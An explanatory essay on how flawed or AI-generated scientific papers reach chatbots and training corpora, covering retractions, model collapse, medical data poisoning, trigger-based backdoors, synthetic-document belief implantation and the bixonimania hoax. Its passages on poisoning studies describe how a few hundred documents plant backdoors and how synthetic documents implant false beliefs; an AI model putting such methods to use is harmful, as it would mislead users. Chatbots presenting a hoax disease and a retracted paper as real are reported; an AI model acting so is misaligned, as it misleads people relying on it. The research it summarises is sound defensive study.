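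A search tool with internet access could check whether a paper has been retracted before citing it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in a random sample, so a tool that checked OpenAlex's retraction field would catch nearly all retracted papers.

At least one widely used chatbot was still missing retractions in late 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper as the most directly relevant and called it peer-reviewed, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This single case doesn't show how often the failure happens.

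Looking up retractions would not catch the green-light paper, because no journal has published it, so none can retract it. The tests of retracted papers also don't show how often AI tools cite machine-written papers from repositories. But chatbots can repeat claims from invented papers, as they did with bixonimania, an eye condition that a researcher made up and described in fake preprints.

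## AI-generated papers as training data

AI-generated papers in a training corpus can harm later models in two ways. If developers train on a lot of machine-written text, new models may become less accurate and produce less varied output, a problem researchers call model collapse. A model may also learn a single false claim, such as the 18 percent improvement from green light, without getting worse at anything else.

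Evidence that AI-generated papers cause model collapse does little to show that they teach models false claims, and the reverse is also true. Collapse can happen without false sentences in the training data, and a model can learn a false claim from text that people wrote.

### Which papers reach training collections

Developers of commercial models rarely publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders rely largely on public collections. One of the best known, The Pile, was released by the research group EleutherAI in 2020 and includes arXiv papers, PubMed Central articles and PubMed abstracts. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), the two PubMed sources account for most of the medical concepts in The Pile. A bad article in a biomedical journal therefore has a more direct route into such a collection than a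 bad deposit on Zenodo.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe arXiv's full text as a standard component of training corpora. To compare hypotheses from language models with those in recent papers, they used 121,640 preprints from bioRxiv, medRxiv, ChemRxiv and three social science servers. They left out arXiv because a model that had trained on a paper might reproduce its hypothesis, and because most computing and mathematics papers don't test hypotheses. Their choice suggests that models are less likely to have trained on the full text of papers from the servers they used, but it doesn't prove that no developer has done so.

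Papers can also enter a corpus through the open web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of millions of gigabytes of web pages. A Zenodo record has its own page with a title and description, so a crawler could collect the green-light paper's main claim without downloading the PDF. It could also collect copies from blogs and networking sites.

Archives differ in how easily their papers get into training data. Developers can download papers from arXiv and PubMed Central in bulk, while a paper on a small server for AI-written work may be included only if a web crawler finds it and the developer's filters keep it. The number of AI-generated papers in a collection also depends on its date. The Pile was finished before ChatGPT existed, so it contains hardly any, but a new collection from the same sources would contain many more.

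### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues published the first well-known result on collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a model on real data, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. In one test with a small language model and text from Wikipedia, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors by the ninth generation.

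Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one paper in 1,000 reports that a treatment had no effect, and a model generates 1,000 new papers, each with the same chance of reporting a null result. The chance that none of them does is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. In that case, a model trained only on the new papers has no examples of null results. Common material survives many more rounds of copying, so the models' output becomes more uniform.

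How much the models degrade depends heavily on how much of the original data stays in the training set. In the harshest version of the *Nature* experiment, each new model trained only on the previous model's output. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. In one series of models, each new collection replaced the previous one as training data, and in the other it was added to all the earlier stories, including the originals.

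When new stories replaced old ones, the models' predictions of the original kind of text got worse with each generation. By the eighth, one model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant." When new stories were added to the old ones instead, predictions stayed as good or improved for every model size tested. The larger size of the accumulated collection doesn't fully explain this difference. In a further test, a growing number of new stories replaced the old ones, and the models still got worse, though more slowly.

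The results for images were less reassuring. Models trained only on faces generated by the previous model ended up producing nearly the same face every time. Accumulating the images instead of replacing them slowed the decline but did not stop it, and later faces lost details such as glasses. A model can therefore lose uncommon features even when its average error stays under control.

### The regression formulas

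Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose there are $T$ real data points, each with $d$ inputs and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Someone fits a model to the real data, uses it to generate $T$ new data points with fresh noise, and fits the next model. The test error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the values given by the true relationship.

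Dohmatob and colleagues had already worked out the test error of the model in generation $n$ when each new dataset replaces the last:

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for adding each new dataset to the old ones:

$$E_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

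The sum in brackets never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

With ten inputs, 111 data points per generation and a noise variance of 1, the fraction at the front of both formulas is 10/100, or 0.1. The errors are then as follows:

| Generation | New data replace old | A growing amount of new data replaces old | New data join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
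| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

When new data replace old, each generation adds its own noise to the noise it inherited. When new data are added to the old, the newest batch makes up half of the dataset in the second generation but only a tenth by generation ten. Its noise then shifts the model's weights a tenth as much as it would if the batch were the whole dataset, and because the error is measured as a square, it adds a hundredth as much error. In the middle column, a larger dataset averages out more of the new noise, but nothing keeps the models close to the original data, so the error grows without limit.

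A bounded error can still be harmful. By the tenth generation, the accumulated dataset has 1,110 points, of which 111 are real. If all 1,110 were real and independent, the error would be about 0.009 instead of 0.15. Adding machine-made data to the real data doesn't ruin the model here, but it adds nothing the model could use to improve. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result from Kazdan and colleagues, in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

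### Which case resembles real archives

An archive like arXiv keeps its papers from 2015 when it adds those from 2026. Training collections have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Real archives are therefore much closer to the case in which data accumulate than to the case in which each generation's output replaces all earlier data.

Real archives have another advantage over that experiment because scientists keep adding new observations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which a regular supply of new real data prevented collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* describes adding only the latest model's output to the real data, which also avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

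Some parts of the literature could still resemble the bad case. A new subject might have only a dozen papers, ten of them written by a model, and no large body of older human work. A developer who trained a specialized model only on recent papers would also lose much of the protection that older papers provide.

These experiments also differ from archives because the researchers fed one model's unselected output to the next, whereas people choose which machine-written papers to upload and often edit them first. That selection can remove nonsense like the eighth-generation stories. But selection can also make the literature less varied if authors prefer papers with exciting results.

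Bao and colleagues found a sign of such a preference in language models. Of the human-written papers they studied, 0.8 percent contained a hypothesis that some effect does not exist, and all 26 models proposed such hypotheses much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors proposed one, no model did. Scientists seldom publish failed experiments, so the models may have learned this bias from human papers. AI-generated papers could then strengthen it in the next training corpus.

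Across 39 million papers in the wider literature from 2010 to 2025, the share without any statement of a null result also rose after ChatGPT's release. The timing doesn't show that AI caused the change, since publishing habits may have shifted for other reasons.

Newer models' output isn't always less varied, however. Bao and colleagues found that models without step-by-step reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as diverse as those of human authors. Models have also become much more capable since machine-written text spread across the web, as OpenAI's proofs show, so any collapse has been too weak to offset that progress.

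### Medical misinformation in a training corpus

The formulas for collapse measure average error, so they can't show whether a model will learn one particular false claim. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* tested this directly by replacing a small part of The Pile with invented medical misinformation and training models on the altered dataset.

In the most quoted test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with misinformation about vaccines. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate, and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 percent. NYU Langone reports that standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had been poisoned.

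Of the training experiments, this one is closest to the worry about bad papers, because the models learned from false medical text mixed into an ordinary corpus. But the 2,000 articles all pushed misinformation about vaccines, as a deliberate campaign would, and the effect was modest. The team also added the articles directly to the training data, so the result doesn't show how many would have passed a developer's filters.

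### 250 poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are safer because each false document is a smaller part of their larger training corpus. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on about 260 billion tokens.

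Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it received the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor.

The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack.

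Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016 percent for the largest model. They worked about equally well in both, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text.

The model in this result learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, which is different from treating a false claim as true. The rest of the corpus didn't explain or contradict the trigger string, so the model only had to learn one simple association. But thousands of documents contradict a false claim about vaccines, so the result doesn't show that 250 fake papers would make any model treat such a claim as true, though news of the result can give that impression.

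The green-light claim is in between, because almost nothing in the corpus would contradict it. A fixed number of papers might therefore be enough to teach it to models of any size. This is a guess, since Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, including one that made a model switch from English to German and another that made it comply with harmful requests.

They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In the test with German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

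### Implanted beliefs

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied whether training on documents can give a chatbot something close to a belief in a false claim. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, such as one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model turned each description into 40,000 documents, including news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and further trained a finished chatbot, Llama 3.3 70B, on the mixture, separately for each claim.

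The researchers tested whether a model would use a claim as well as repeat it. After the training on cakes, for example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. The models often applied the false claim in such tasks. The models usually kept to it when another model argued against it over four turns, and even when the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false.

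Plausible claims took hold much more firmly than implausible ones. Claims about recent events and technical details took hold well, but the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was fragile. A model would use the false law in physics problems, yet identify it as wrong when asked to criticize a text that contained it. The green-light result doesn't contradict anything most models would have learned, so it would probably be one of the easier claims to implant.

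Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents themselves:

- **Number.** Models usually began to adopt a claim with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
- **Variety.** Paraphrases of one description were enough to change answers to direct questions, but more varied documents made the models much more likely to use the claim in other tasks.
- **Consistency.** Documents that stated the claim clearly and did not contradict each other worked best. Looking realistic mattered much less.
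- **Apparent credibility.** Attributing the claim to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made almost no difference.

Slocum and colleagues' result on credibility is worrying for archives because it suggests that a model can learn as readily from an anonymous deposit as from a paper by a well-known laboratory. When Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting tables, most favored the more credible sources. Models may therefore use signs of credibility when they answer from documents they are given, but make little use of them during training. Slocum and colleagues cite an earlier study suggesting that models can learn to trust reliable-looking sources, so their own result may not apply to every kind of training.

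The biggest difference between these experiments and one bad paper is dilution:

| Experiment | Planted text | Share of the training text | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical misinformation | 2,000 articles | 1 token in 100,000 | To produce somewhat more harmful medical content |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 documents | About 1 token in 620,000 | To write gibberish after a trigger |
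| Slocum and colleagues, main test | 40,000 documents | 1 document in 2 | To use a false claim in many tasks |

The green-light paper is a single document of perhaps 7,000 tokens, or about one in every two billion tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion. The experiments show that training can teach a model false claims, but they give no reason to expect that one paper would do so. Hundreds of papers repeating the claim would be a more serious concern, particularly if they discussed it in different contexts.

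### Documents labeled as false

Archives and journals could try to limit the damage by labeling bad papers, for example with a retraction notice or a warning that a model invented the results. Slocum and colleagues tested whether labels like these stop a model from learning the labeled claims.

Researchers put a disclaimer at the top of every training document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another version also listed the false parts. A third attributed the document to the imaginary country of Makebelievistan. These labels weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones.

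The models could interpret the warnings. When the researchers directly asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false. But during training, a model only has to predict the next token. After a one-sentence warning, the document continues for hundreds of tokens as if the claim were true, and training makes all of those tokens more probable.

One approach did prevent the false beliefs. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false description was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully, and they suggest that it had learned the false material as part of a role. The same instruction worked much less well at the top of ordinary documents, so an archive probably couldn't copy this method by adding a line to a PDF.

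These tests used thousands of documents that affirm the claim everywhere except in the disclaimer. An article that explains why the green-light study is fake would contradict the claim throughout, and it might teach a model something different. Labels are still useful before training, because a developer's software can use them to exclude labeled papers.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

One of the best-traced errors in training data outside experiments is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," which has no scientific meaning. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) follows it back to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitized them read straight across two columns of text and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other.

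The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared again in papers by Iranian scientists in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a translation error. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025, the nonsense phrase appeared in 22 papers indexed by Google Scholar.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them excerpts from the original papers and checking how they continued the text. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

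This is good evidence that an error in the scholarly record can enter a model's training and reappear in its output, but weaker evidence that the models would use the phrase in other contexts. The prompts came from the papers where the error began, so a model could have been completing a badly scanned passage from memory. Common Crawl is an inferred source, because OpenAI has not released its full training data.

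The phrase became more common in papers during the 2020s, and language models may have helped spread it. But authors could also have copied it from earlier papers or made the same translation error again, and the 22 papers alone are not enough to tell which happened.

The case also shows how hard it can be to correct an error once it has spread. Elsevier tried to defend the term's use in one of its papers before issuing a correction. A developer who deleted every document containing the phrase would also remove the articles that explain why it is wrong.

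### Linking an AI-generated paper to a later model

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from scanning and translation errors, so it doesn't show an AI-generated paper changing a later model. The training experiments don't show this either, because researchers wrote the false text for the experiments and added it to the corpus themselves. Ma lists AI training data among the systems that unreliable papers pollute, but doesn't measure the effect on any model.

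Such a case would be hard to prove even if it had happened. An investigator would need to find a claim that appears in only one AI-generated paper, know that the paper was in the training corpus, and test the model without web search. With web search, the model might find the paper while answering, as could happen when a chatbot repeats the invented disease bixonimania.

The most convincing test of whether a model learned a claim from an AI-generated paper would be to train two copies of the model, one with the paper and one without, and compare their answers. This is practical for a small model but very expensive for a leading one. A cheaper method is to compare a model trained before the paper appeared with one trained afterwards. But the newer model will differ in many other ways, and it might produce the claim without having trained on the paper, because a language model wrote the paper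 and a similar model could invent the same plausible result.

If another company's new model started using the name Elena Vasquez for invented scientists, the name could have come from the fake papers on Zenodo, from machine-written novels, or from conversations with Claude that people posted online.

### Filtering and deduplication

Developers train on only part of the text they collect, so a bad paper has to get through several steps before it can affect a model. A common type of filter scores each document by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, such as reference works or textbooks. This removes a lot of spam but is less likely to remove an invented study, because formal prose, numbered sections and a list of references raise a document's score.

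Filtering by source is simpler. A developer can leave out repositories that don't review papers, but would also lose their theses, datasets and negative results. Keeping only journal articles wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the fabricated references in Zhao and colleagues' estimate were in PubMed Central.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. One method breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, and calculates how many sequences two documents share:

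$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{sequences in both documents}}{\text{sequences in either document}}$$

Suppose two versions of the green-light paper each contain 3,000 sequences and share 2,950. Their overlap is 2,950/3,050, or about 97 percent, so the software would keep only one. The student's article has 6,000 sequences and shares five with the paper, an overlap of less than 0.1 percent, so the software would keep both.

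Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that removing duplicates is worthwhile. When they kept the total amount of training the same, repeating a smaller set of documents many times taught plausible claims about as well as using 40,000 different ones. Deduplication would reduce those repeats to one copy of each document, but it can also discard corrections. If the second version of a paper changed 18 percent to 8 percent, the software might keep only the first version.

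A developer can also check a model's answers after training. The medical misinformation team built a program that compares a model's claims with a database of known medical relationships, and NYU Langone reports that it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. The program works best for well-studied drugs and diseases. If a claim is too new or obscure to be in the database, the program can only show that the database doesn't support it.

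Machine-written text can also be useful training data, and developers often generate it on purpose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues treated as real data, and very small models learned to write coherent English from it.

Developers who generate their own data know where it came from, can choose its subjects and can discard the failures. In mathematics, they could have a model write thousands of proofs and train the next model only on those that the proof checker Lean accepts. They have no comparable test for an invented sleep study that a crawler has collected from the web.

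## How a speculative claim comes to look validated

A claim can gain credibility without ever entering a model's training data. If enough papers and chatbots repeat it, readers may mistake the repetition for confirmation. The result is apparent validation, the look of independent support without any new evidence. The argument that repositories and AI systems produce it has five premises:

1. Someone deposits a speculative claim in a repository.
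2. Indexing makes the claim findable.
3. People or AI systems repeat it.
4. Readers or software count the repetitions as separate support.
5. Readers and later AI systems become more confident in the claim.

If all five hold, a claim can look well supported although nobody has tested it. *The Human Guarantee* (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, warns that "citation does not constitute replication" and that repetition could create an impression of agreement. The letter doesn't measure this risk.

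Most claims probably drop out along the way. If half of them dropped out at each of the four steps after deposit, 625 out of every 10,000 would still reach the end.

### Objections to the premises

Depositing speculative work is reasonable because repositories exist partly so that people can share ideas they can't yet test. A paper titled "Could green light affect memory?" misleads nobody. But later papers can mislead readers if they repeat the claim without the words that marked it as speculative, because those readers may never look at the original.

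A paper that can be found may also go unread, especially if it is new, uncited and on a crowded subject. This objection probably defeats the argument for most bad papers, but it is weaker for narrow subjects and for AI systems, which can read papers that no person would bother with.

Many scientists read what they cite, and they sometimes cite a paper to criticize it. But authors now also cite works that do not exist, which nobody can have read, and some of these works have citation-only entries in Google Scholar. A few careless repetitions can be enough to make a speculative claim look validated, even if most scientists are careful.

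It is more doubtful that readers count repetitions as evidence. Specialists ask how many experiments have been done, and people who write systematic reviews check whether several papers describe the same patients. But these checks work only if readers can see that two papers share a source. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes one way a shared source gets hidden. An author learns about a study from someone else's article, then cites only the study. If the article misdescribed the study, the author may repeat the mistake, and readers will see what looks like a separate reading of the original.

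AI systems may be easier to mislead than specialists, since the models Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to a table that appeared twice.

Readers might reasonably become more confident in a claim when they see it repeated. If knowledgeable people repeat true claims more often than false ones, each repetition is some evidence for the claim. But a repetition is usually much weaker evidence than a new experiment, and a reader who treats the two alike can reach a very different conclusion.

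### Copies and independent sources

Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely. Two laboratories that recruit their own volunteers and take their own measurements are nearly independent. The student's article is not independent of the green-light paper it quotes, because if the paper's 18 percent figure is wrong, the article repeats the error.

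Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. The reader then finds a paper that supports it. If such papers appear for 60 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, the paper is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by it gives

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3 = \frac{3}{99}, \qquad \text{a probability of } \frac{3}{3+99} \approx 3\%$$

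Now suppose the reader finds four more papers with the same claim. If all five are independent and equally strong, the reader should multiply by 3 five times:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{99}, \qquad \text{a probability of } \frac{243}{243+99} \approx 71\%$$

But if the four later papers only copied the claim from the first, they would contain it whether or not it was true. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 3 percent.

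The middle column of this table is for authors with some judgment, who repeat 22 percent of the true claims they read and 20 percent of the false ones. Each repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

| Papers found | All independent | One source, repeated with some judgment | One source, copied blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
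| 4 | 45.0% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

A reader who mistakes copies for independent sources would conclude that the claim is probably true, when it is still very likely false. Even the 3 percent is too high for the green-light paper, because the man never ran the experiment. He would have reported the same result whether or not the claim was true, so a reader who knew this would stay at 1 percent.

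### Beta amyloid in muscle disease

Researchers built up this kind of support for a medical claim long before chatbots existed. Many papers stated that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibers. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected the English-language PubMed papers that addressed this claim. He found 242, with 675 citations among them about the claim, and traced which earlier work each paper cited for it.

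Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported finding the protein or related molecules in patients' muscle. Two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibers. The other seven patients each had five or fewer affected fibers, in a type of sample that usually contains thousands of fibers.

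Authors cited the four supportive papers far more often, and support then grew largely through papers with no data of their own. If a review cites four experiments and three later articles cite the review, twelve chains of citations lead from those articles to the experiments, although nobody has done a new experiment. Greenberg calls these chains citation paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

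Greenberg named several distortions that contributed to this:

| Distortion | What authors did | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored papers that conflicted with the claim | The four supportive papers got 94% of 214 citations, and the six critical ones got 6% |
| Amplification | Cited papers that had no data on the claim | 95% of citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group |
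| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning | Three articles cited a largely negative study as confirmation, which led to 7,848 supportive paths |
| Citation transmutation | Turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became a statement that the protein appears first |
| Dead end citation | Cited a paper that did not address the point | Nine of 37 citations about how early the protein appears |
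| Back door invention | Cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations in seven papers |

He classes the last four as forms of invention, along with title invention, in which a paper's title claims experimental results that the paper doesn't contain.

Some of this can happen without bad faith. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also published contrary findings. One of those contrary papers was never again cited by its own authors for its data on beta amyloid, although they made 104 citations to other experimental papers on the subject. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Bishop admits to a similar lapse. For a year or two, Bishop's talks on children's language disorders left out a twin study that contradicted three others, even though Bishop had worked with its authors and knew the results well.

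Greenberg suggests that the muscle literature was an information cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view instead of relying on their own knowledge. Each person who joins makes the view look more popular without adding information. Joining can also bring in funding. The US National Institutes of Health released nine grant proposals it had funded on the subject, and eight contained citation bias or some form of invention.

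Greenberg did not test whether the claim is true. He examined only one belief, so his counts can't show how common such cascades are, and another researcher checked his reading of only 17 percent of the papers. But the habits he describes are not limited to research on one disease. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* calls selective citation endemic and lists amplification among the common errors.

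Greenberg also simulated what would have happened if every author who supported the claim had acknowledged comparable critical papers available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers counted as authorities by the same measure that had favored the supportive papers. Readers would have seen a divided literature instead of near-unanimous support.

### The bixonimania hoax

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease to see whether chatbots would treat it as real. They called it bixonimania and described it as a pink discoloration of the eyelids caused by blue light. They published two blog posts about it on Medium, then two papers on the preprint server Preprints.org.

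The server received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and posted it the next day. The paper describes software that diagnoses the disease from photographs with 92 percent accuracy, and estimates that one person in 90,000 has it. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), submitted on 4 May and posted on 6 May, describes a randomized trial in which a month of blue light made people's eyelids pinker. All the authors are fictional.

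The team made little effort to fool anyone who read the papers. The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* contains the words "this entire paper is made up." The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals." Both papers credit a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, for its work in "advanced trickery," and one thanks a professor for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser," according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

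A dermatologist who missed the jokes could still have noticed the scientific errors. The papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is roughly green through red. They sort patients into skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six numbered types. The abstract of *Bixonimania* divides fifty participants between two groups, but a table lists fifty in each.

But neither abstract contains a statement that the research is invented, so a person or search tool that used only the abstracts would miss the plainest warnings. The reference lists could also reassure a hurried reader. Six of the 19 references in the two papers have "bixonimania" in the title, which made a disease a few weeks old seem to have a literature already.

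Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. *Nature* reported these answers, and Smithsonian magazine quotes them. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, but others mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light.

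That November, an article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal, repeated the claim. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the trial preprint.

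Banchhor and colleagues added that research on the mechanism was underway, although the preprint had only called for such research. Their wording made the disease sound more established, much as in Greenberg's examples of citation transmutation. Their statement follows a discussion of screen time, which their own data had linked to darker skin around the eyes, so a reader could easily have taken the hoax disease as an explanation for that finding.

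Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Nature* described the hoax on 7 April, and Preprints.org withdrew the trial preprint three days later for "fabricated and non-authentic content." The server also took down the other preprint. The trial preprint had been online for 23 months. The timing suggests that publicity, not routine checking, led to its removal.

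The hoax is good evidence that a claim can spread from a deposit to a chatbot and a journal, but weaker evidence that anyone treated the repetition as confirmation. A chatbot that found both preprints and the Cureus article might have counted them as three separate sources, but the quoted answers don't show whether any did. Those answers are only examples, so they also can't show how often chatbots rejected the disease.

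People invented the disease, planned the papers and chose where to put them, so the case tests how a claim gets from a repository to a chatbot, not the effect of machine authorship. The made-up name made this unusually easy, because no genuine paper would come up in a search for "bixonimania." The man's green-light paper would have to compete with real research on light and memory.

### Search or training

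The chatbots could have learned about bixonimania in training or found it by searching the web. For the answers from April 2024, search is much more likely, because developers finish collecting training data well before they release a model, and material about the disease had been online for only a few weeks.

A chatbot could also have invented an answer. If a user asks about a rare disease called bixonimania, a model that knows nothing about it may still reply that the disease is rare and intriguing. Copilot's answer could have arisen this way. Unless the user had mentioned blue light, Gemini's answer is harder to explain without the hoax, because it gave blue light as the cause, as the hoax did. When a user asked only about eyelids and blue light, the name must have come from the team's texts.

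It is less clear that the preprints caused the early answers. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised at how much weight AI systems seemed to give preprints, but the first one was not online until 26 April. Any answer from earlier that month must have relied on the blog posts, so strict screening by the repository would not have prevented it.

Training is a more plausible explanation for later answers. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* quotes Osmanovic Thunström as saying that the project began with knowing that most language models learn from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. A model trained in 2025 could well have learned from the posts and preprints, but it would probably have learned the claim only weakly, because Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to implant a belief.

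Someone could test whether a particular model learned the claim that blue light causes bixonimania in training by turning off its web search and asking what causes the condition, without hinting at the answer. If its answers consistently named blue light, it probably did.

### AI research systems

Some AI systems now search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments or simulations, and write papers about the results. If those papers go into repositories, later systems can read them. Chauhan worries that this loop will worsen the existing bias toward publishing successful experiments over failed ones.

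To measure the bias, Chauhan defines a "null result gap":

$$\Delta = \text{share of published hypotheses presented as successful} - \text{share that are true}$$

For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and got the original result in about 36 percent of them. But a replication can fail even if the effect is real, for instance because it had too few participants, so the true gap could be smaller. Chauhan presents 0.56 only as a rough estimate.

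Ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while, is a good example of what could go wrong. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication across many laboratories in 2016 found little evidence for it. An AI system that retrieved only the early studies could propose ego depletion as a promising basis for new research. If it then wrote a favorable review of those studies, the next system would find one more supportive source, even though nobody had run another experiment.

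A stricter judge could stop such a paper, but Bao and colleagues found that AI judges were lenient. They compared AI ratings of research hypotheses with ratings by 5,259 scientists. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of a nine-point scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

The models also scored machine-made ideas higher than human ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the human authors' hypotheses. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference. A research system that used such a model to choose its next project would rarely discard an idea and would tend to choose machine-made ideas over human ones.

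Newer models may judge better than the 2025 models in this study, and extra training also helps. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' preferences, and it matched those preferences considerably better than existing AI judges did. Approving a bad hypothesis also does limited harm if someone then tests it honestly, because a system that runs a sound experiment adds evidence even if the idea came from a biased literature.

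Many such experiments could still be worth less than their number suggests if the same model designed them all. Suppose $n$ studies are equally accurate and the correlation between any two studies' errors is $\rho$. Their average is then only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent studies:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

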